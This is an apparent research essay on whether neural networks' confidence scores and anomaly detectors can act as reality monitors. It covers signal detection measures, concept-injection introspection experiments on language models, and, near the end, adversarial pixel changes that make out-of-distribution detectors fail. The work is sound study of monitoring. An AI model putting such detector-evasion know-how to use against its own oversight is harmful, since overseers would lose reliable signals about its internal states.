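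The size of the factual advantage is hard to interpret. If the other model's states contain private information about its own success, a probe that learned to use that information will be misled on exactly the questions where the two models differ. This may account for some of the gap. But the probe can only be misled in this way if models' states contain private information about their own success, so the result is still evidence that they do.

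For an ordinary road-sign classifier, the input-only control has a theoretical limit. The classifier's hidden features depend only on the photograph, $h = g(x)$, so any score computed from $h$ is also a function of $x$. A large enough input-only predictor could contain a copy of the classifier and reproduce the score exactly. A second-order network that beats a small input-only predictor may do so only because it has better features.

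The control is decisive only if the state can vary while the input stays the same, which is the first requirement for a reality monitor. If the car's software sometimes carries over old features, the same picture of empty road can occur with or without an active stop-sign pattern. An input-only predictor must give both cases the same score. The earlier version of ConfidNet could score them differently, but it would probably give the carried-over sign a high score, since its features are those of a clear stop sign. To reject the sign, a second-order network would need information about the current frame as well as the features, and training examples in which the two don't match.

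## Measuring confidence scores with type-2 signal detection theory

ConfidNet predicted a CIFAR-10 classifier's errors with a higher AUROC than a CIFAR-100 classifier's errors. Right and wrong answers are easier to tell apart when the classifier's task is easier, so the higher AUROC doesn't show that ConfidNet was a better judge of the CIFAR-10 classifier. Psychologists have the same problem when they compare people's confidence ratings, and they can correct for it with signal detection theory. The theory distinguishes a type-1 task, judging the world, from a type-2 task, judging whether one's own type-1 judgement was correct. Psychologists can then use performance on the type-1 task to work out how good performance on the type-2 task could be.

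### Sensitivity to the world

Suppose a network only has to tell stop signs from yield signs, and an engineer tests it on 1,000 of each. It answers "stop" for 841 of the stop signs, a hit rate of 0.841, and for 159 of the yield signs, a false-alarm rate of 0.159. Its sensitivity is

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

The function $z$ is the same as $\Phi^{-1}$ in the formula for language models' self-reports. Here $z(0.841) = 1$ and $z(0.159) = -1$, so $d' = 2$.

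Maniscalco and Lau (2014) set out the model behind this formula in *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*. Each photograph produces one number $x$, the evidence for "stop". Across photographs, $x$ follows one Gaussian for stop signs and another with the same spread for yield signs, and $d'$ is the distance between their means in standard deviations. The network answers "stop" whenever $x$ is above a criterion $c$. If the means are at 1 and −1 and $c$ is 0, the network favours neither answer. Raising $c$ to 0.5 lowers the hit rate to 0.69 and the false-alarm rate to 0.07, but $d'$ is still 2.

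### The best possible confidence ratings

In the same model, confidence requires only two more criteria, one on each side of $c$. An answer is more likely to be right when $x$ is further from $c$, so the observer is confident when $x$ lies beyond the outer criteria. With outer criteria at −1 and 1, the share of right answers given with confidence is

$$\frac{1 - \Phi(1 - 1)}{1 - \Phi(0 - 1)} = \frac{0.500}{0.841} = 0.59$$

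and the share of wrong answers given with confidence is

$$\frac{1 - \Phi(1 + 1)}{1 - \Phi(0 + 1)} = \frac{0.023}{0.159} = 0.14$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. These shares are the type-2 hit rate and the type-2 false-alarm rate. Stricter outer criteria lower both, and plotting one against the other for every possible setting gives the type-2 ROC curve. The area under the curve is the type-2 AUROC, which is the same measure as the AUROC for failure prediction in earlier sections.

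An observer who rates confidence this way uses all the evidence that went into the decision. The type-2 AUROC is then 0.66 when $d' = 1$, 0.80 when $d' = 2$ and 0.90 when $d' = 3$. These observers are equally good at judging their own answers given their evidence, and only the difficulty of the task differs. Fleming and Lau (2014) point out in *How to measure metacognition* that when $d' = 0$, every right answer is a lucky guess, and nobody could tell these guesses from the errors.

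Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, used this relationship to define meta-$d'$. It is the $d'$ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce the confidence ratings that someone actually gave. Dividing it by the actual $d'$ gives the M-ratio:

$$\text{M-ratio} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

Suppose the engineer gives the network a different confidence score, which passes its threshold for 59% of the right answers and 36% of the wrong ones. An ideal observer with $d' = 1$ and outer criteria at about ±0.73 would produce these rates, so meta-$d'$ is about 1. Since the network's actual $d'$ is 2, the M-ratio is 0.5. In the test of 2,000 photographs, about 1,000 right answers pass the threshold with either score, but about 114 errors pass with this score, compared with 45 with the ideal one.

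Putting the type-2 rates straight into the formula for $d'$, as Park and colleagues did for language models' self-reports, is simpler, but the result changes with how readily the observer is confident. Fleming and Lau explain that the formula assumes two Gaussians with equal spread, and the evidence behind right and wrong answers doesn't have that form even when the evidence for the two signs does. For the ideal observer with $d' = 2$, this type-2 $d'$ is 1.12 with outer criteria at ±0.5, 1.30 at ±1 and 1.50 at ±2, although the observer uses all the evidence every time.

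### Sensitivity and calibration

Type-2 sensitivity is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, while calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the proportion of answers that are right. A system can have either without the other. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of someone who reports 100% confidence in every right answer and 99% in every wrong one. Sensitivity is perfect, because a threshold between 99% and 100% removes every error, but calibration is very poor. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes the opposite case, a model that reports 90% confidence in every answer and is right 90% of the time. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are right.

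An engineer can often repair calibration by testing the system and assigning new percentages to the old scores. This doesn't improve sensitivity, because the answers stay in the same order. A reality monitor would need a suitable threshold as well as good sensitivity, since it has to accept some states and reject others. Michel explains blindsight by a wrongly assumed noise level, which would put the threshold in the wrong place.

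### Applying the method to a classifier's score

To measure a classifier's score in this way, the engineer must label each test image by whether the classifier's answer was right. The usual AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution inputs is not a type-2 measure, because its labels record where each image came from. In the earlier example of 800 familiar signs and 200 foreign ones, a perfect novelty detector has an AUROC of 1 for telling the foreign signs from the familiar ones, but a type-2 AUROC of only 0.70. It accepts 84% of the classifier's right answers (760 of 910) but also 44% of the classifier's errors (40 of 90).

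Mistakes in the correctness labels can also change the results. Cacioli measured how well four language models' confidence tracked the correctness of their answers to trivia questions, using software to mark the answers. Compared with human markers, the software missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it often failed to recognise a correct answer inside a longer sentence. With better marking, the model whose confidence had been the most informative fell to third. The apparent tendency for less accurate models to have more informative confidence weakened on one set of questions and disappeared on another.

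The M-ratio also requires a task with two possible answers, because the signal detection model assumes a single axis of evidence. A network that sorts signs into forty types doesn't have such an axis, and neither does a system that answers open questions. Cacioli withdrew the M-ratios reported in an earlier version of the paper for this reason. The earlier analysis had no pair of alternatives to supply a real $d'$, so it treated "correct" and "incorrect" as the two stimuli and high confidence as the response. The $d'$ and meta-$d'$ then came from the same table of confidence against correctness, which forced their ratio to be close to 1.

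Cacioli's replacement works for any number of possible answers. It divides the mutual information between confidence and correctness by the entropy of correctness:

$$\frac{I(\text{correct};\, \text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

A value of 0.3 means that knowing the confidence removes 30% of the uncertainty about whether the answer is right. Unlike the M-ratio, this measure does not compare confidence with the evidence available for the answer.

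Even in a two-choice task, the M-ratio depends on the assumption of equal spread. If the evidence varies more for stop signs than for yield signs, confidence may track correctness better for one answer than for the other. Maniscalco and Lau showed with simulated data that unequal spread can be mistaken for a difference in metacognition between the two answers, and vice versa. In *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*, Maniscalco recommends assuming equal spread unless a separate experiment has measured the spread without using confidence ratings.

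*Measuring metacognitive performance* (Guggenmos, 2021) found that the M-ratio still depends weakly on task performance despite correcting for it, and that with the usual number of trials the same person can get quite different values on different occasions. *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) compared the M-ratio with many alternatives and found that none clearly outperformed it. Every measure that didn't correct for task performance depended strongly on task performance. Having too few trials is less of a problem for software, which can classify tens of thousands of images.

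### M-ratios of language models

Servajean and Servajean gave three language models two-choice tasks and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5. In the first task, the models decided whether a phrase was positive or negative, and in the second, whether a sentence came from speech or writing. In the third, they decided whether a sentence was missing a "the", which the researchers had deleted from half the sentences. Each model judged 20,000 phrases in the first task, where errors were rare, and 10,000 sentences in each of the other two.

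| Task | Model | $d'$ | Type-2 AUROC | M-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 3.27 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 2.30 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Missing "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
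| | Mistral-Medium-2508 | 1.24 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

All the M-ratios are below 1, so the confidence ratings never reflected all the evidence behind the answers. GPT-5's type-2 AUROC fell from 0.87 on the sentiment task to 0.73 on the speech-or-writing task, but its M-ratio stayed almost the same, so the lower AUROC reflects a harder task rather than worse self-assessment. The two measures can rank systems in opposite orders. For example, DeepSeek's confidence ratings on the sentiment task had a higher AUROC but a lower M-ratio than Mistral's on the speech-or-writing task.

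In a separate experiment, the prompt warned that one of the two answers carried a high risk, and GPT-5 gave that answer less readily. On the sentiment task, its criterion moved from 0.25 to −0.63 when one answer was risky and to 0.93 when the other was. A reality monitor's output is supposed to guide action in a similar way, but the models gave no confidence ratings in this experiment, so the results don't show whether the same internal signal guided both their ratings and their decisions.

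In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) tested six models on general-knowledge questions, school mathematics and common misconceptions, and asked for confidence from 0 to 100. They report M-ratios from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2. These M-ratios are not comparable with those in the table. Dai and Wang calculate meta-$d'$ with the simple type-2 formula that Fleming and Lau reject, and they also derive $d'$ by splitting confidence by correctness, the problem that led Cacioli to withdraw the earlier M-ratios.

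Dai and Wang's data on the ratings themselves are easier to interpret. The three most common ratings made up at least 78% of each model's reports. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100, but only 79% of those answers were correct. Dai and Wang also found that a scale from 0 to 20 raised their M-ratio for every model, for example from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. But a new scale may also change how often a model's ratings pass the threshold, which can change the simple type-2 $d'$ without any change in self-assessment.

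Cacioli took the average log-probability of the words in each answer as the model's confidence, rather than using verbal ratings. On one set of trivia questions, the type-2 AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemma-2 to 0.85 for the base version of Llama-3, and the information measure ranged from 0.15 to 0.30. Keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 63% to 80% for Gemma-2 and from 48% to 74% for Llama-3. Gemma-2 was more accurate, but its confidence was less useful for choosing which answers to keep.

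All three studies measure answers to questions, not percepts. The task with the missing "the" comes closest to perception because the answer depends on what is on the page. Even in that task, the label indicates whether the answer was right, not whether some internal representation of the sentence was accurate.

The method applies directly to a two-class image classifier. The engineer counts hits and false alarms to get $d'$, divides the confidence scores into a few levels, and finds the meta-$d'$ that best fits the share of right and wrong answers at each level. The result would measure how well the score separates correct labels from incorrect ones. To bring the test closer to PRM, the engineer could change the type-1 question from "stop or yield?" to "is a sign causing this activity now?" and include cases in which the activity has an internal cause.

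### Perfect scores without a monitor

The ideal observer in Maniscalco and Lau's model has no second mechanism. It compares the evidence $x$ with one criterion to choose an answer and compares the same $x$ with two more to decide whether to be confident. A two-class network with softmax confidence does essentially this. If $x$ is the logit for "stop" minus the logit for "yield", the network answers "stop" when $x$ is above 0, and its softmax confidence is

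$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-|x|}}$$

Softmax confidence depends only on how far $x$ is from 0, so a threshold on confidence is the same as a pair of outer criteria. If $x$ follows the two Gaussians in the model, softmax confidence has an M-ratio of exactly 1. It is only a formula applied to the numbers that produced the answer, and no part of the network receives a perceptual state and assesses it.

PRM requires a verdict on whether the activity reflects the world now, which softmax confidence doesn't give. One could call measuring the distance from the criterion a minimal kind of monitoring, since the result is about the answer and not about the sign. But in that sense every classifier with a softmax output monitors itself, which Doerig and colleagues consider absurd.

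A score can have an M-ratio above 1 without any access to the classifier, as the snow detector from the earlier example can. The classifier mislabels 30% of the snowy half of the photographs and 2% of the clear half. If the errors are equally common for stop and yield signs, the classifier is right on 84% of the photographs, and its $d'$ is about 2. The snow detector treats the classifier's answers as confident on every clear photograph and not confident on every snowy one. It accepts 58% of the right answers and 6% of the errors, whereas an ideal observer that accepts 59% of the right answers also accepts 14% of the errors. The detector's meta-$d'$ is about 2.6, so its M-ratio is about 1.3.

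This is possible because the test mixes easy and hard photographs. Fleming and Lau assume that task difficulty is roughly constant, so that variation in confidence and accuracy comes from noise inside the observer. If the engineer tested only snowy signs, the snow detector would give them all the same score and its meta-$d'$ would be 0. But an ordinary classifier has no internal noise, so all the variation in its evidence comes from the photographs. A high M-ratio, like an error probe, therefore needs to be compared with an input-only predictor.

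A low M-ratio doesn't rule out a monitor either. Fleming and Lau note that meta-$d'$ falls both when noise enters the evidence used for confidence and when the confidence criteria shift from trial to trial, so a low value doesn't show which of these happened. A system could have a good monitor whose output becomes noisy before it reaches the confidence rating.

The M-ratio measures how much information about correctness reaches the score, but not how the score is produced. Servajean and Servajean do not claim that their models genuinely monitor themselves, and Cacioli defines metacognition by how well confidence tracks correctness, without requiring a distinct second-order system. Researchers have to intervene in the system to identify the mechanism, for example by removing an agent's model of itself and measuring which abilities the agent loses.

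### Confidence as a measure of consciousness

Lau developed both meta-$d'$ and PRM. Consciousness researchers often use confidence ratings to decide whether someone perceived a stimulus consciously, a practice Michel defends in *Confidence in consciousness research*. If someone identifies stimuli better than chance, but their confidence doesn't track which answers are right, that is evidence that they perceived them unconsciously.

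For Michel, evidence of unconscious perception has to come from the M-ratio over many trials, not from low confidence in a single answer. If an experimenter paid participants $100 each time they answered "guess", they would all say "guess", but their perception would stay the same. Michel compares the M-ratio to pouring water from a bucket of perception into a bucket of metacognition. If less water arrives than was in the first bucket, there is a leak, which could be unconscious perception.

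The M-ratio would be a perfect measure of consciousness if four conditions held: unconscious activity made metacognition less efficient, all conscious activity was available to metacognition, people used that activity optimally, and conscious activity did not lead people to report things that aren't there. An M-ratio of 0.7 would then mean that conscious perception accounted for 70% of someone's sensitivity. Michel accepts that real people don't meet all four conditions, but argues that only the first is needed for the method to measure consciousness at all, and that failures of the others make it less accurate.

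The evidence for that condition comes from experiments on people. Vlassova and colleagues (2014) showed participants moving dots that they could not consciously see, then asked them to judge which way another cloud of dots was moving. When the hidden dots moved in the same direction as the cloud, participants were more accurate, but their confidence and meta-$d'$ did not change. Persaud and colleagues (2011) tested GY, the patient with blindsight, and matched his accuracy in the blind and sighted parts of his visual field. His bets still tracked his accuracy better in the sighted part.

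Memory lapses, noise and changes of criterion can also lower the M-ratio, so Michel recommends comparing conditions that differ as little as possible except in consciousness. This is hard to achieve because the M-ratio tends to fall when people become more cautious about reporting high confidence, and the techniques that hide a stimulus from awareness probably make them more cautious.

Michel's defence does not extend to machine scores because it depends on evidence that, in people, conscious activity informs confidence in a way that unconscious activity does not. Researchers can check this using blindsight and hidden stimuli, where they have other grounds for thinking that perception is unconscious, but a classifier provides no such cases. If we applied the ideal interpretation to softmax confidence with an M-ratio of 1, we would have to conclude that the network perceives every road sign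 consciously, and the softmax formula gives us no reason to believe that.

Hallucinations are the most relevant complication for a reality monitor. Someone with a vivid hallucination may be confident and wrong, which lowers the M-ratio even though the experience is conscious. Michel suggests checking which type-2 rate has changed. Unconscious perception should mainly make people less confident in right answers, while hallucination should make them more confident in wrong ones. An engineer could make the same comparison for the car. If its software began to carry over stop signs from earlier frames, the share of errors made with high confidence would rise. But that share would also rise if the car encountered more cows that the network confidently labeled "yield", so the engineer could not tell from the type-2 rates whether the errors began inside the network or on the road.

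## Testing detectors by disturbing the network instead of the input

An engineer who causes a car's errors deliberately knows where they begin. Most detector experiments disturb the input photograph, for example by blurring it or replacing it with a photograph of a cow. A few researchers have instead left the input alone and disturbed the activity inside the network.

### Why ordinary test images are not enough

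An ordinary classifier's hidden features depend only on the photograph, $h = g(x)$, and so does any score computed from them. Suppose the score is low whenever the network's activity is weak. The score might measure the weak activity itself, or it might pick out the kind of photograph that makes this network's activity weak. Both descriptions apply to exactly the same photographs, so no collection of test images can show which is right.

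Inspecting the detector's code shows which numbers it takes as input. This settles whether the detector has access to the state, but it doesn't settle what the score is about. To find that out, the engineer needs a second source of variation, a disturbance $u$ inside the network:

$$h = g(x, u)$$

A score that depends on the activity can then change while $x$ stays the same. The first requirement for a reality monitor therefore matters for testing as well as for the theory. In a network where $u$ is always zero, a monitor of photographs could do everything a monitor of states does, equally well.

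*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows how easily researchers can overlook this. In one earlier experiment, language models had to predict labels computed from their own hidden states. The labels indicated how strongly a model held to a fact it knew, such as the capital of France, when the prompt contradicted it. Gemma-3-27B predicted one set of labels with 48% accuracy, which looked like evidence of introspection. But a linear probe reached 57% using only the stored codes for two names, such as "France" and "Rome", which contain no information about the rest of the prompt or the model's later processing.

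### The two-way test

A good test includes both an ordinary input whose internal representation the engineer has corrupted and an odd input that the network represents correctly. Without the odd input, the engineer can't tell whether a detector is responding to the corruption itself or only to unusual activity, which an odd photograph can also produce.

The table applies this to the road-sign network. It includes two versions of the corruption because random noise usually makes the activity look abnormal, while a carried-over sign does not.

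| Case | Detector of odd photographs | Detector of odd activity | Reality monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign stop sign, represented correctly | Flags | Flags if the features are unusual | Accepts |
| Empty road, with random noise added to the features | Accepts | Flags | Flags |
| Empty road, with a stop-sign pattern from an earlier frame | Accepts | Accepts | Flags |

If the engineer tests only familiar photographs and adds noise to the features in half of the runs, a detector of unusual activity could reach an AUROC of 1 and look like a reality monitor. Its AUROC drops to 0.5 if the engineer instead compares the noisy runs with undisturbed runs on foreign signs whose features are equally unusual.

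### Faults in the hardware

Bits stored in computer memory sometimes flip, for example when cosmic radiation strikes a chip. In an image classifier, this is a real case of a corrupted representation, because the input photograph stays the same. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, deliberately flipped bits in image classifiers, either in the trained weights or in a layer's output. They ran 143,000 training images through each network and recorded the lowest and highest activation at many points. Their detector flags any run in which an activation falls outside its recorded range.

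This works because the most harmful flips produce enormous numbers. Flipping the top exponent bit of a standard 32-bit floating-point number turns 0.5 into about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$, while the highest normal activations in ResNet-50 were between 1 and 45, depending on the layer. The detector caught 99.7% of the cases in which flips in that network's weights made a right label wrong, and all of the cases in which flips in layer outputs did.

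Some flagged runs still produced the right label. In another network, VGG-16, these made up 18% of the flags for output flips, and Geissler and colleagues count them as false alarms. That is reasonable for a failure predictor, but a reality monitor would be right to flag these runs, because the activity was corrupted even though the label was right. But only 1% to 3% of all single-bit flips pushed an activation out of range, and most of the others probably changed the activity very little.

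The experiment covers only half of the two-way test, because it included no unfamiliar photographs. Guérin and colleagues did use unfamiliar images to test Outside-the-Box, which also flags hidden features that leave their recorded ranges, so a range check can respond to odd inputs as well as to faults. A stop-sign pattern from an earlier frame would pass the check, because all its activations are in range.

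Language models can report some disturbances in words. In *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026), researchers showed each model one sentence and asked whether its processing had been disturbed. Without a disturbance, no model answered yes more than 12.6% of the time. When the disturbance was at full strength, all but three models answered yes at least 66% of the time if the researchers had switched off random units, and at least 95.9% of the time if they had added random noise. This is probably an easy version of the test, because strong noise makes activity abnormal in many ways at once.

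### Concepts inserted into a language model

The best-known experiment of this kind inserts something meaningful. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, work that Anthropic first released in 2025, tested whether Claude models notice a concept that a researcher has added to their activity. To get a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activity on the prompt "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for other words. The experiment then adds this pattern $v$ to one layer with strength $\alpha$:

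$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

The prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and asks whether the model detects one. The prompt is the same with and without the injection. A trial counts as a success only if the model reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept and then names the concept correctly.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 control trials without an injection, the production models never claimed to detect one. That result is consistent with a false-alarm rate as high as about 3%, so $d'$ for detecting injections was at least about 1. The reports therefore carry information about the injections, but most injections went unreported or unidentified. Weak injections usually went undetected, and strong ones dominated the output. When Lindsey injected "dust" strongly, the model claimed that a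 faint speck of dust was present.

To check whether the injection simply makes the model more likely to say yes, Lindsey injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The rate of yes answers did not rise. Random patterns had to be larger for the model to detect any, and even then it reported only 9 out of 100. Lindsey suggests that the model may have a mechanism that detects when activity differs from what is expected in that context.

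Other groups soon found similar effects in models whose weights are public. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, tested 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen3-235B reported 3.6% to 53.9% of injections, and Llama 3.1 405B reported 4.3% to 31.7%. Neither model gave a false alarm in its control trials (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). These rates exclude incoherent responses, which were common at some layers.

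Models can also carry more information about the injection than their answers suggest. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found signs of detection in the middle layers of a Qwen model, but these faded in the last layers, where the output shifted to denying the injection. When they added a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing the activity associated with refusals from Gemma-3-27B raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. A low detection rate may therefore reflect a bias against answering yes, similar to a strict criterion in a person.

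### Injections and odd prompts

The control for yes answers came out worse for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B than for Claude. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that a general shift towards yes fully explained Llama's apparent detection. They then injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one, a question on which such a shift can't help. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing, but only for injections in early layers.

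In one of Lederman and Mahowald's stranger controls, Qwen claimed 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands when given a strong injection at the layer where it detected injections best. It reported injected thoughts more often at that layer, so a greater tendency to say yes explains only part of the effect. The model also often noticed an injection without identifying it. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then largely guess what it is.

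*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* describes how this could work in Gemma-3-27B. By default, some features in later layers push the model towards answering no. Features in earlier layers respond to disturbances in many directions and suppress those later features, which allows the model to say yes. An odd prompt could in principle trigger such a circuit in the same way.

Singh and colleagues tested this possibility, and their experiment comes close to the two-way test. In some trials they injected a concept, and in others they left the activity alone and put an odd text before the question that told the model it was obsessed with the concept and had to relate everything to it. Gemma-3-27B reported an injection in 10.9% of the real injection trials, 48.5% of the odd-text trials, and none of the ordinary trials. Because it could report only an injection or nothing, some of the wrong answers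 may have been its best way of reporting that something was odd.

Even when the models had a third option for manipulated prompts, they still confused these with injections. Llama-3.1-70B's answers to one version of the question did contain some information about the source. It reported an injection in 40% of injection trials, 17% of odd-text trials and 12% of ordinary trials. But in injection trials it reported a manipulated prompt almost as often, 38% of the time. Training might improve this. Singh and colleagues cite a Qwen model that other researchers trained to detect injections, which detected 95.5% of them without false alarms, but point out that such training may create a narrow skill that the model did not have before.

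### Injected objects that models report seeing

Vision-language models, unlike text models, have a clear counterpart to the difference between seeing and imagining. In *Did I See It or Think It?*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026) used these models to test reality monitoring directly. On each trial the model had to name the main object in the image, say whether a researcher had injected a thought, and name that thought. The researchers chose the image and the injected concept independently.

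Only one of the six models, Gemma-3-27B, did well at naming injected concepts. With a plain grey image, it reported 44.7% of injections. In 34.7% of trials, it also named the concept without claiming to see it. It gave 3 false alarms in 972 trials without an injection.

Stronger injections made the model more likely to mistake the concept for something in the image. It reported seeing the injected object in none of the trials at the lowest strength, 23% at twice that strength, and 51% at four times. We would expect this error from a reality monitor that relied mainly on how far activity stands above the noise, because it would classify a strong enough internal signal as external.

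Where the concept entered the network also mattered. When the researchers added a visual pattern for an object to the activity that represents the image, the model reported seeing the object in up to 62% of trials and almost never reported an injection. When they added random patterns in the same place, the model reported an injection in up to 46% of trials and saw no particular object. It could therefore detect an anomaly in its visual activity, but not one that looked like a normal percept, which is the same failure as with the carried-over stop sign.

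The error also occurred when the model captioned real photographs. Injecting an absent object in this way made 87% of the captions mention it, including one that described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra. Without the injection, no caption mentioned the object.

The model's reports of the source depended heavily on the prompt's wording. The original prompt stated that an injected thought is separate from the image. When Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues removed that sentence, the share of trials in which the model claimed to see the injected object rose from 23% to 65%. A monitor that sorted activity by its cause should not need this reminder, although the reminder might affect only the reports, not the sorting.

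### Noise in the human visual cortex

People also make mistakes when researchers disturb their perceptual activity. Michel cites an experiment in which Rahnev and colleagues (2012) induced noise in the visual cortex of participants who were judging a stimulus. The participants became less accurate but more confident, whereas an ideal monitor would have lowered their confidence.

The excitability of visual neurons, or how readily they fire, also varies naturally from moment to moment. When it is high just before a trial, people more often report a stimulus that isn't there. In tasks that involve telling two stimuli apart, they also rate their confidence and the stimuli's visibility higher, even when they are no more accurate.

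Michel explains these results by proposing that the monitor is calibrated to a fixed level of noise. In an invented example, a population of neurons fires at an average of 10 spikes per second without a stimulus, with a standard deviation of 5, and the monitor accepts anything above 20. Noise alone passes 2% of the time, and a stimulus that adds 15 spikes passes 84% of the time. If high excitability raises all the activity by 8 spikes and the monitor doesn't adjust, noise passes 34% of the time and the stimulus 99.5%. The monitor now accepts far more noise, but $d'$ stays at 3 because the stimulus still adds 15 spikes and the spread hasn't changed.

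A fixed criterion can also explain why confidence rose as accuracy fell. In the earlier model of two signs with average evidence of 1 and −1, suppose an observer is confident when the evidence is beyond 1.5 in either direction. Doubling the spread from 1 to 2 lowers accuracy from 84% to 69% but raises the share of confident answers from 31% to 51%, because more of the evidence lands far from zero.

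This calculation also weakens the findings' support for PRM. The modeled observer has no separate monitor, so the findings would also fit a brain without one.

### How strict the test should be

If PRM is right, the human reality monitor sometimes accepts noise that an experimenter has put into the visual cortex. Failing a machine whenever it accepts corrupted activity would therefore be too strict, because people would fail too. But excusing every failure as a wrong assumption about noise would mean that no result could count against a detector.

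The excitability example suggests a way to distinguish these. The engineer can hold the disturbance at one level and measure how well the score ranks externally caused activity above internally caused activity, then repeat this at other levels. This measure, the AUROC, doesn't depend on the threshold. A monitor with a wrong noise assumption may have its threshold in the wrong place, but its AUROC should stay well above 0.5 at each level. If the score doesn't respond to the cause of the activity, its AUROC would be near 0.5 at every level.

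The test should also control for cues that only happen to accompany the disturbance. Singh and colleagues describe a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the total size of the activity exceeds a limit. If injections always increase that size, the rule detects them reliably without representing anything about where the activity came from. They suggest testing cases where the activity is large without an intervention, and cases where an intervention leaves its size normal. For the car, the engineer could compare vivid, real signs with faint patterns carried over from earlier frames.

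The hardest version of the test uses an exact copy of the activity that a real sign produced. A detector that receives only this activity cannot tell the copy from the original, so a fair test must also supply other evidence about what caused the activity, such as the current video frame or a record of what the software has carried over.

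## Inputs that deceive detectors, and the errors of human reality monitoring

An input can usually deceive a detector with much less than an exact copy of a real sign's activity. Very small deliberate changes to a photograph can make a strong detector accept an unfamiliar image or reject a familiar one. People's reality monitoring also fails, and PRM's defenders use these failures as evidence for the theory. So the fact that a detector makes errors can't show whether it is a reality monitor, though the kind of errors it makes might.

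### Changes too small to see

Fort (2022), in *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, tested a large vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. A detector using the model's Mahalanobis distance separated CIFAR-100 photographs from unfamiliar CIFAR-10 ones with an AUROC of 0.98, slightly better than people, who reach about 0.96. Fort then altered 128 of the unfamiliar photographs, changing each colour value by at most 1/255 of its range. The AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.41 for Mahalanobis distance, from 0.94 to 0.27 for softmax confidence, and from 0.97 to 0.72 for relative Mahalanobis distance. An AUROC below 0.5 means the detector usually ranks an altered unfamiliar image as more familiar than a familiar one.

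Such small changes matter partly because an image contains so many values. The transformer's images have 384 × 384 pixels in three colours, or 442,368 values. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of these values, with weights of equal size, some positive and some negative. If each value moves up or down by $\epsilon$ at random, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically moves in proportion to $\sqrt{442{,}368}\,\epsilon \approx 665\,\epsilon$. If all the changes push the score the same way, it moves in proportion to $442{,}368\,\epsilon$, 665 times as far. Real scores aren't simple sums, but the example shows how a detector can tolerate random noise and still fail when someone chooses the changes.

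Later detectors have the same weakness. *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings* (Mirzaei and Mathis, 2024) tested eight earlier detectors, including four designed to resist deliberate changes to images. On unaltered images, their AUROCs for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 ranged from 0.76 to 1.00. When Mirzaei and Mathis changed each pixel value in both the familiar and the unfamiliar images by up to 8/255, the AUROCs ranged from 0.01 to 0.38, and the detector that had scored 1.00 fell to 0.02.

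Their own detector adds a layer in which features drift towards stable resting points, with separate ones for familiar and unfamiliar images. In the simplest case, a feature $z$ with a resting point $z^*$ follows

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = -2(z - z^*)$$

so a disturbance of 0.1 shrinks to 0.014 after one unit of time. This detector kept an AUROC of 0.80 on the altered images. On unaltered ones it reached 0.88, lower than four of its eight rivals, so some of the resistance came at the expense of ordinary performance.

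Making a simple score resistant afterwards helps less. In *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026), deliberate changes to the inputs cut the AUROC of softmax confidence on CIFAR-10 to 0.04. The paper's smoothing method raised it to 0.53, barely better than guessing. AUROC can also overstate how safe a resistant detector is. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025), stronger changes lowered one such detector's AUROC by only 6.72% but doubled its FPR95.

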